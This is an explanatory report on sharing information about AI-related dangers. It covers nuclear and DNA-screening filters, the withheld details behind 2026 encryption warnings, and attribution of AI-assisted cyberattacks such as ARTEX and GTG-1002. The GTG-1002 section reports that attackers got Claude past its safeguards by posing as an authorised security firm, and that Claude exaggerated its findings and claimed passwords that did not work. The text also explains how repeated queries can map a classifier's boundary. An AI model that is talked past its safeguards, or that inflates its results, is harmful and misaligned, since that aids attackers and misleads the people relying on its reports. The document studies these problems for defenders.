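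The researchers then worked with the companies that make the software to update its threat databases and adjust its settings. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, as Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec. The team published its paper in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in use.

Comparing the thousands of early misses with the 3% that the patched tools missed doesn't show how much the tools improved. The early figure counts variants of every kind, while the 3% is a share of only those that the researchers considered most likely to keep the original protein's function. Focusing on these makes sense, because a variant that doesn't work is harmless. But the researchers worked only with computer predictions, so they don't know how the real proteins would behave. If the predictions are poor, the 3% might include many of the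 variants that work, or none of them.

*Science* normally expects authors to release their data so others can check the work. Here, a full release would have given readers a collection of redesigned toxins and shown which ones the old software missed. The researchers therefore arranged tiered access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Anyone can read the paper. Scientists who want the more sensitive data or software must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews their requests. Approved applicants sign an agreement that restricts further sharing. IBBIS can relax the limits if the danger lessens.

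Tiered access resembles need to know, but doesn't require a security clearance. IBBIS can approve a German professor with a good reason for access as soon as a committee has read her application, while the US government would not normally give her a clearance. Tiered access also offers weaker protection, because leaking the data is a breach of contract rather than a crime that can lead to prison, as leaking classified information is.

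### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, the people who found the danger shared a way to block it and held back the details.

| | Nuclear classifier | DNA-screening patch |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed secret | The NNSA's test results and weapons knowledge | The sensitive sequences, data and software |
| What others received | A list of warning signs for Anthropic, and a method for other developers | A software update for screening companies, and a public paper |
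| Result in testing | Caught 94.8% of harmful prompts | Caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences |
| Where it works | In the conversations with Claude that Anthropic monitors | At companies that use the patched software |
| Who can repeat the test | People with clearances | Researchers whom IBBIS approves |

A filter is much more useful to defenders than a warning without details, such as the one officials issued about cryptography in December 2026, because a company can install a filter without understanding the threat behind it.

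The DNA patch also protects against more AI tools than the nuclear classifier does. Someone who wants nuclear help can avoid Anthropic's classifier by using a different chatbot, but a person who redesigns a toxin with any AI tool, including an open-weight model on a private computer, still needs the physical DNA, and the patched software checks the order. The patch covers only orders from companies that use it. IDT, which makes synthetic DNA, says governments should give companies incentives to follow good screening practices.

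Both filters screen for known dangers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described the harder future problem of predicting which entirely new synthetic proteins might be dangerous. A patch based on known toxins does little to help with that.

### Can outsiders check the filter?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and "security theater". She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

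Morland's article is one reason to doubt this, because he reached sensitive conclusions without access to secret documents. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, did the same in 1976 when he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. A model that can combine public sources as skillfully as a good physics student might therefore be dangerous even if it has never seen secret information.

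But outsiders don't know whether Claude could do this when the NNSA tested it. The benefit of catching 95% of harmful conversations depends on how much the model's answers would help a weapons programme. They might be useless or save it years of work, and only the NNSA and perhaps a few people at Anthropic can judge which is closer to the truth.

Outsiders can still test whether a company's safeguards work as a whole, as GAO did when it got four chatbots to help plan attacks. Its investigators checked the plans with experts and site visits and found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, according to the Associated Press's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO published its conclusions and withheld the prompts. But MeriTalk reports that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance. Experts also didn't need clearances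 to check these plans, as they would for answers to nuclear questions.

The missing evidence could come from cleared testers who work for neither the NNSA nor Anthropic. They could write prompts that Anthropic has never seen, run them through the classifier and publish only the number of prompts, misses and false alarms. None of these numbers would help anyone build a bomb. Uncleared physicists could measure the false alarms themselves, using questions from textbooks and the news, if Anthropic showed them which questions the classifier flagged. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) demands verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions, and these tests would partly meet that demand.

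The DNA patch is easier to check because IBBIS can give independent researchers the data they need to repeat the tests. Regular retesting matters more than the original 97% result, because the design tools will improve and the patch will become outdated.

### Can a filter give away the secret?

A filter can reveal something about the information it protects. If people can see which questions it flags, they can ask many similar ones and note where its response changes. Each yes-or-no response gives at most one bit of information, so 20 responses could in principle identify one possibility among about a million. An adversary might learn which technical details the government considers sensitive and infer from them which approaches work.

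Mapping a filter's boundary is much harder if the filter works silently. In its first deployment, Anthropic's classifier monitored conversations for later review, so users saw no reaction to learn from. Anyone who asked dozens of near-identical questions about weapons would attract attention. Designers can also make the filter deliberately broad, so that it flags many harmless topics close to the sensitive ones. This causes more false alarms, for instance for students of nuclear engineering.

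These defences fail if someone steals the classifier, because the thief can query it privately for as long as they like. This gives the NNSA a reason to limit how many companies hold the list or a classifier trained on it.

### Developers without clearances

Those limits favour large companies. OpenAI, for instance, has researchers with security clearances who were to review how the national laboratories used its models in nuclear security work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. A start-up with 30 employees is unlikely to have researchers with clearances. Zhang and Henderson accept that private conversations with officials may work for a few large developers, but argue that smaller ones need a clear process for getting their models tested.

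The government has known about this problem since at least 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security published a report on AI and chemical and biological threats that called for common guidance among agencies on what to classify. The report also proposed threat training for model testers who passed a background check or obtained a clearance. Mary Ellen Callahan, the official in charge, said that AI companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job" (FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*). The background check is more promising for small developers because it is cheaper and faster than a clearance. It would be enough to let them see a list like the NNSA's if the list is unclassified, but not the test results behind it.

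Foreign testers may also be denied access to new models. In September 2026, US officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to a Politico report based on unnamed sources. Earlier that month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model. A filter can't make up for this, because British testers need the model itself to find problems that the Americans missed.

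For open-weight models, sharing the NNSA's list more widely would help only a little. A developer could use it before release, to test the model or to remove dangerous material from the training data. After release, anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out, so protection has to come from controls on physical materials, as it does with synthetic DNA. Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments might concentrate on such measures instead of trying to restrict information. Phillips concluded much the same from his student design in 1976, when he called for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

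## What happens when officials warn without saying what was found?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about a new kind of encryption, including the full mathematics for anyone to check. Two days later, US officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. They didn't say which kind of encryption was affected or how serious the weaknesses were, which left defenders with almost no details. The announcements came so close together that many people thought they were the same one.

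### The encryption in question

Before two computers can exchange secrets online, they have to agree on a key over a line that others may be listening to. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. The same methods produce digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update comes from its supposed source.

RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than finding 53 and 61 from 3,233. For a number with more than 600 digits, ordinary computers using publicly known methods can't find the factors in any useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a curve with a rule for moving from point to point. The private key is the number of steps, and the public key is the point where they end. Working out the number of steps from the end point is so hard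 that a 256-bit key protects data about as well as a 3,072-bit RSA key. P-256 and Curve25519 are two common curves of this size.

A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations, though nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. NIST finalised its first standards for it in August 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Only the holder of the private key can find the grid point closest to a given position. The main drawback is extra data. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, count 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic curve.

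Spies can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until they can read it. Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs five years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old system will still be sensitive 25 years from now. If spies break the old encryption in year 12, they can read everything they copied during the first five years, because the hospital's new encryption doesn't protect those copies. Signatures carry less of this risk, because an attacker gains nothing by forging last year's login. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti making the same distinction between long-lived secrets and short-lived logins.

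### Anthropic's lattice papers

Unreleased Claude models produced the results. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, meaning faster once the problems are large enough. This can be harmless, because the new method may be slower on smaller problems. As an invented example, suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 50√*n*. At size 10,000 the new method needs 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but at size 400 it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁰.

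The standards are on the harmless side of that line. Anthropic said its method was "still dramatically slower" than existing ones at real key sizes, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026). Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped review the work, told ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough for the attack to break the weakest versions of the standards. The weakest version of ML-KEM is only meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key is to guess, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, so an attacker would do better to use existing methods.

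The attack exploits the repeating pattern that keeps keys short in "structured" lattices. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices, although it still considered the two standards among the strongest available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern and are slower to use. None of the papers affects RSA or elliptic curves, and Anthropic found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers.

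Anthropic had privately sent its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Some of them belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers that published its assessment on the same day as the papers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but said it was unclear whether any improvement could make the actual standards easier to break. The panel advised organisations to keep adopting post-quantum cryptography at the highest security level they could manage, and asked NIST to standardise more systems that rely on different mathematics.

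The panel has ties to what it reviewed. Lyubashevsky's employer developed the algorithms behind both standards, and an Anthropic engineer was the first to draw wide attention to the panel's website, although he said the panel was independent of the company. These ties matter less than usual because the papers are public and a sceptic can redo the calculations.

Because the panel had the details, it could also compare risks. Abandoning lattices would have kept organisations on RSA and elliptic curves for longer, and a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. People who had heard only that "AI has found a weakness in post-quantum encryption" might easily have stopped their upgrades, which would have left them worse off.

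### Two weeks of rumours

Between the private sharing and the publication, outsiders had only hints. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes how the rumours spread. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, but didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out. On 28 November an app developer posted that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

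Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen a draft, finally announced that the result didn't concern RSA. After the papers came out, he asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's NCSC, called the AI companies' silence "a clown show".

Two weeks is a reasonable time to check a difficult mathematical result. But Anthropic could have published one sentence in that time saying that RSA and elliptic curves were unaffected. This would have stopped the worst of the rumours without helping attackers.

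### The warnings of 2 December

The US government's warning came in three documents, and eight technology companies added a statement of support.

| Document | Audience | Description of the danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA release | Operators and suppliers of national security systems | Together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |
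| NSA guidance | Mainly the same systems and their contractors | No claim that any algorithm is broken | Six technical steps |
| Joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Industry and the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances | Upgrade quickly, in cooperation with the government |
| Statement by eight companies | All organisations | None | Adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible |

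There can be "a significant threat" without an "immediate and widespread threat." The joint statement on the NSA's website rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Its wording still allows for a flaw that only a few well-equipped attackers could use today, or one that will affect everybody in five years. The NSA's release also includes quantum computing in the significant threat, while the joint statement assesses only the AI advances. The agencies made their assessment "in consultation with" the companies that had reported the discoveries. Those companies know the findings best, but they also have a reason to avoid a panic over their own products.

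Most readers won't analyze the wording this closely. Someone who saw only the NSA's release could reasonably have thought the threat needed an immediate response, while someone who saw only the joint statement could have thought it didn't. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. The agencies could have said much the same in one document and indicated roughly whether they were worried about the coming months or years.

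The NSA's guidance was much more practical. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes six steps, the first of which is to list everywhere an organisation uses cryptography. Organisations should then move their servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, because the methods that combine post-quantum and conventional encryption work only with that version. On many servers this means changing settings. They also need to replace the certificates that identify machines, re-sign their software with new algorithms, install suppliers' updates, and isolate anything they can't upgrade. The NSA still requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are both based on lattices, at their highest settings, so Anthropic's papers evidently hadn't changed its position on lattice cryptography.

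Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement is two sentences long and contains no technical information. Its signatures matter more than its text because these companies run a large share of the world's browsers, phones and cloud services and can upgrade many customers without asking them to do anything.

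Britain followed on 3 December. The NCSC advised organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their highest-priority upgrades by the start of 2031, a date it had set before the warning. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said this was soon enough to manage the risk, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He also said 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. That figure probably refers to encryption, since signatures have been slower to change. Whitehouse evidently knew something about the discovery, so his decision to keep the 2031 date is modest evidence that he didn't expect a practical attack soon.

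### Confirmed facts and unconfirmed reports

Officials have confirmed that American AI companies told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. Whitehouse called the finding new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use. A Wall Street Journal article, which ran in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, reported that an unnamed US official said the finding was different from the one Anthropic had published. Some news reports still gave Anthropic's papers as the reason for the warning.

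As of early December, neither the agencies nor the companies had said which algorithms were affected or which companies had found the weaknesses. They hadn't said whether an attack would need a quantum computer, what it would cost, or whether anyone had made it work even on a small example.

In the most specific report, one person familiar with the matter told NBC News that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need before they could break P-256 and Curve25519. NBC also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA was unaffected, according to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. TRT Haber's *Panik yapmayın ama bu bir tatbikat değil* reports that an industry expert who had been briefed told CNN that a model had found a theoretical method but hadn't broken the encryption. The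 two accounts are compatible, but both rest on people the public can't question.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed on the record that his company had received a briefing. He called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This conflicts with NBC's report that RSA was safe. Prince may have been giving cautious advice, since organisations have to replace both eventually.

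Others looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. It told operators to remove several methods, including some widely used ones, but allowed larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. From this, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The guidance is weak evidence for that conclusion. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that none of the methods on the removal list had approval for national security systems in the first place. The NSA could have written the same list by copying its existing rules.

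Nobody has publicly explained why the details are missing, and the public evidence fits several explanations. The details may be classified, or the reviewers may not have finished checking the work. The companies may also be following coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw holds back the details while others prepare a fix. The NSA said the companies had acted to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries, which is the usual language for this practice, and Prince said he couldn't give all the details "yet".

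### What defenders could do without the details

The warning was useful because one action covers most of the possibilities. An organisation that moves to post-quantum cryptography stops relying on both RSA and elliptic curves, so it doesn't need to know which of them has the problem. Much of the preparation, such as listing where it uses cryptography, would be worthwhile even if the discovery turned out to be a mistake.

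The warning helped much less in deciding what to upgrade first. Suppose a bank has 100 systems, of which 60 rely on 256-bit elliptic curves and 40 on RSA, and it can upgrade 20 a month. If it knew that only the curves were weak, it could fix every exposed system in three months. If it didn't know and picked systems at random, it would have upgraded about 36 of the 60 by then, leaving about 24 exposed. The bank can still start with the systems that hold the most sensitive data or that attackers can most easily reach, but it has little basis for judging which systems attackers will be able to break first.

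Temporary fixes are also hard to choose without knowing what was found. Moving from a 256-bit curve to 3,072-bit RSA makes sense if NBC's source is right, but is wasted effort if the flaw is the one Prince's advice addresses.

Hybrid encryption combines a post-quantum method with a conventional one, so an attacker has to break both. A common version pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519. Anthropic's papers slightly weakened the long-term case for structured lattices, which ML-KEM relies on, and that is a reason to want a sound second layer. But if the NBC report is correct, Curve25519 is the layer that is failing. ML-KEM would still protect the data, but an organisation using this pair would have less protection than it thought if ML-KEM were later broken, and might prefer to pair ML-KEM with something else.

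Cloudflare could plan using information that a bank running its own servers didn't have. Whitehouse said that most individuals and small businesses could leave the upgrade to their suppliers, which is true if those suppliers are large technology companies. But the company that supplied a water utility's 15-year-old control equipment may no longer exist.

### Publish or wait?

Openness has worked well in cryptography before. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a claim that a quantum computer could efficiently solve a central lattice problem, which would have undermined the standards NIST was about to issue. Experts found an error within eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. If Chen had told only a government, and its reviewers had missed the error, officials might have steered everyone away from sound encryption without being able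 to explain why. Fewer people can check a secret result, and AI-written mathematics especially needs careful checking.

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that there had been "little reason" to keep Anthropic's lattice result secret for so long, since it posed no immediate danger (quoted in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*). His reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to the undisclosed discovery, which officials say affects encryption that people use today.

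The case for delay is stronger if the discovery could lead to a working attack. A browser's maker can often repair a flaw within days, but millions of organisations have to replace a flawed elliptic curve themselves, and Britain has given its most important systems until 2031. Publishing the method could hand it to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies years before most defenders were ready. The Standard, citing The Information, also reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

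But secrecy is unlikely to last until 2031. If two companies' models found weaknesses in the same curves, as NBC reported, another company's or a foreign government's model could find them too. Delay therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use the time, and they are more likely to use it if they know what the threat is.

The agencies could have named the affected algorithms and roughly estimated what an attack would cost, while keeping the method secret. The bank could then have upgraded the right 60 systems first. The drawback is that naming a curve tells attackers where to look, and people search harder when they know a solution exists. But once NBC had named two curves, attackers already had that hint, and careful defenders still couldn't rely on it.

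The companies could also prove that the discovery is real without explaining how it works. Outside cryptographers could choose a curve that is smaller than 256 bits but still too hard for any published method, and ask the companies to find its private key. Anyone can check the answer in a fraction of a second. A correct answer would give the public stronger evidence than one official's word that the discovery is "valid", though it wouldn't show how long the full-size curves will stay secure.

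## How much does it matter who is behind an AI-assisted attack?

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers around the world were using ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool. Unlike the December encryption warning, which left out nearly all the technical details, this one explained what the tool did, which systems it was good at breaking into and how to protect them. But Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) reports that the bureau blamed a variety of malicious groups without naming any government, and gave no total number of victims. Most defenders lost little by not knowing who was behind the attacks, because a company closes the same holes whether the intruder is a spy or a thief, but a government considering sanctions needs to know much more about who was responsible.

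### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators attribute an attack mostly by matching it to older ones. Good matches often come from the servers and internet addresses that attackers use. Between 10 and 14 October 2026, someone ran an automated password-guessing campaign against 327 accounts at eight organisations. On 15 October the first reports emerged of a break-in at ConnectWise, an American company whose software backs up other firms' cloud data. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reports that the same internet address appeared in both attacks. Microsoft attributed both to Storm-0940, a group that has been active since 2021 and that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

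Investigators also compare the tools used in different attacks. Malware that only one group has ever used is strong evidence of who is responsible, unlike a program that anyone can download. Since 2021, CrowdStrike has studied the servers, malware and targets of a group it calls Vapor Panda, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, so it has plenty of material to compare with a new attack.

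Working habits include the attackers' language and the hours they work. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The security company Kaspersky found Chinese comments in the attackers' scripts, a Chinese online service, and a control server that the attackers restarted mostly during business hours. These clues suggest a Chinese-speaking operator, but Kaspersky couldn't link the campaign to a known group. More clues like these wouldn't have helped much, because almost any hacker working in China would leave them.

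The choice of targets can reveal a motive, since ordinary criminals have little use for a foreign ministry's emails. Account data can also provide evidence, as an AI company may have each customer's sign-up details, payment records, IP addresses and the full text of their requests.

Attackers can fake much of the evidence used to identify them. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their malware resemble North Korea's, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Investigators therefore want several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake all at once.

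### What "moderate confidence" means

Analysts usually state their confidence in an attribution as low, moderate or high. In American intelligence reports, high confidence means that the judgement rests on high-quality information. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated to justify high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. These levels describe the evidence. Analysts express probability separately, with words such as "likely", which means a 55–80% chance. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Private companies use the same terms but don't have to apply the same definitions.

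A confidence level also applies to one particular claim, and it is easy to lose track of which. On 13 November Amazon published an analysis of ARTEX activity that its decoy computers had recorded. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that the ARTEX tool was involved. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that the activity came from several groups linked to China. Someone who read only one of the articles would have no reason to suspect that the confidence level might belong to a different claim.

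Confidence levels can also change the reported size of an attack. CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine organisations in October. It also told CyberScoop that about 140 of the group's 200 or so targets had been broken into, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports. The larger number includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. Both numbers are legitimate, but repeating "140 victims" without that qualification presents a judgement as a confirmed count.

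### What the developer sees and what the victim sees

An AI developer may learn from an attacker's instructions what the attacker wants, which organisations are being targeted and which attempts failed, including attempts the targets never noticed. The developer is less able to tell which attempts succeeded, because a model may report a stolen password that doesn't work. Amazon had the same difficulty with its decoys and couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have done on other people's systems.

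The victim's logs, by contrast, show the break-in, the commands that ran on its machines and perhaps the data that left, but a command written by a model looks much like one written by a person. One example is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) explains that it contained only plain-language descriptions of tasks, which it sent to a model hosted by Hugging Face to turn into commands. A victim who scanned the file would have found no obviously malicious code, while the requests went through Hugging Face's service.

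Cloud providers see attacks on many customers at once. Each of the eight organisations in the October password campaign could see only the attempts on its own accounts, while Microsoft could see all 151,000 failed log-ins. *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that ConnectWise based its own attribution on evidence "including threat intelligence shared by Microsoft".

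Companies can combine their information to identify attackers. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how its analysts gave OpenAI information from the infrastructure of known hacking groups so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its service. OpenAI had the groups' conversations with ChatGPT, which Microsoft couldn't read, but needed help to recognise whose they were.

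Account data are much less useful if the account is stolen. In the largest campaign that Amazon recorded, attackers searched for other people's keys to AI services and used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more. A developer that looked up one of these accounts would find the name of the customer whose key was stolen. Attackers who run a model privately, as CrowdStrike suspects Vapor Panda may have done, leave no account to look up.

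### The model, the operator and the sponsor

News reports often treat three questions as one: which model the attackers used, who operated it, and which state or organisation, if any, backed the operator. Answering one may be almost no help in answering the others.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its user's nationality. LameHug, which researchers tie to the Russian group APT28, used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports a false claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models. The person who robbed several South Korean banks that autumn used Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok as well as Chinese models. Bessent also said, without offering evidence, that Iran had used a Chinese model in an attack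 that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets. If he was right, investigators who went by the model's origin would have suspected the wrong country.

Knowing which model attackers used helps show whose safeguards failed and which company might be able to ban them. The FBI found that attackers' ARTEX installations most often used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these models had no observable safeguards against requests described as security testing.

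The South Korean bank thefts show how investigators can find an operator. CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address, which hosted ARTEX and an unprotected folder. A document in the folder led to a second server, where the attacker had left records of sessions with an AI coding assistant. In one session, the user had typed a Telegram username and a location in southern China. Even with this evidence, CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike believed the attacker was probably an individual based in China and had not confirmed any link to the state. Some incidents have no hostile operator, as when a developer's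 own agents reach real systems during a test.

The sponsor is usually the hardest to establish. Companies describe groups as "China-nexus", "state-aligned" or "state-sponsored", which mean different things. A hacker may have ties to China without the government knowing about him, or may serve the government's interests without taking its orders. Microsoft's code names reflect some of this uncertainty. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft confirms China link to SharePoint hacks* (2025) explains that "Typhoon" means China and "Sleet" means North Korea, while "Storm" is a temporary label for groups that analysts are still trying to identify. One of these, Storm-2603, appeared to be Chinese but had also worked with ransomware gangs, and Microsoft couldn't determine its goals.

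Private companies may also work between the hackers and the state. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) reports that in October 2026 American and allied agencies tied one such company, Integrity Technology Group, to the Chinese government and accused it of building hacking tools, hosting infrastructure and breaking into networks.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign in which GTG-1002, which later received Anthropic's maximum risk score, had used Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity through its own monitoring in mid-September. Over the next ten days it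 banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public about two months after detecting the campaign, without naming the victims or the agencies.

Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at four to six important decisions in each operation, a role that CNAS calls "strategic" and "supervisory". The percentage depends a lot on what counts as work. CrowdStrike says a hacker working by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. If work is measured in commands, an agent working at that speed alongside such a person would do 97% of it, even if the person made every important decision. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

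The published evidence was better on automation than on attribution. Anthropic described the stages of the attack, the speed of the requests, and how the operators persuaded Claude that it was doing authorised tests for a security company. It didn't publish its evidence for attributing the attack to the Chinese state, so outsiders couldn't check that conclusion.

Security researchers also complained that the report gave defenders almost no indicators to search for. Some dismissed it as marketing. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* replies that AI developers aren't security companies, and that critics shouldn't hold developers' reports to the standards of Microsoft or Google. It adds that without these reports the public would have no evidence of such attacks, because only AI providers can see them.

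The reply is only partly convincing. A company doesn't need to be a security vendor to publish a list of internet addresses. But the attackers relied largely on common, freely available tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list. Anthropic may also have given indicators to the victims privately, since its *Threat Intelligence* says the company shares findings with governments and partner companies "when relevant". Anthropic could have settled part of the argument by stating how many indicators it had shared and with what kinds of organisation.

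### ARTEX

ARTEX began as a tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A Chinese engineer calling himself Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX does not come with an AI model, so each user connects one.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August. Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, by which time the project had more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. He said he had played no part in the attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point later found 2,557 machines that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, 1,608 of them still open to the internet. Legitimate testers also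 use ARTEX, and the count misses installations on private networks, so it doesn't show how many attackers there were. The Chinese security company ThreatBook says one of its engineers wrote ARTEX as a personal project. ThreatBook now sells a commercial edition, but Microsoft hasn't linked the company to any attacks.

NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) notes that the FBI labelled its advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could share it. The FBI reported attacks on finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, warned that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and included indicators. CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", a category that includes ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments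 and infrastructure operators, but MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that it gave no figure and didn't identify the agencies affected.

The known users of ARTEX have little in common. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists several.

| User of ARTEX | Targets | Link to a state |
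|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | ConnectWise, its customers and hundreds of other organisations | Aligned with China, according to Microsoft |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | A Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike |
| A Chinese-speaking individual | South Korean banks, with data on about 67,000 people stolen | None confirmed |
| A gang in South Korea | More than 90 organisations, with about 8.2 million records stolen | None reported; police arrested seven suspects |

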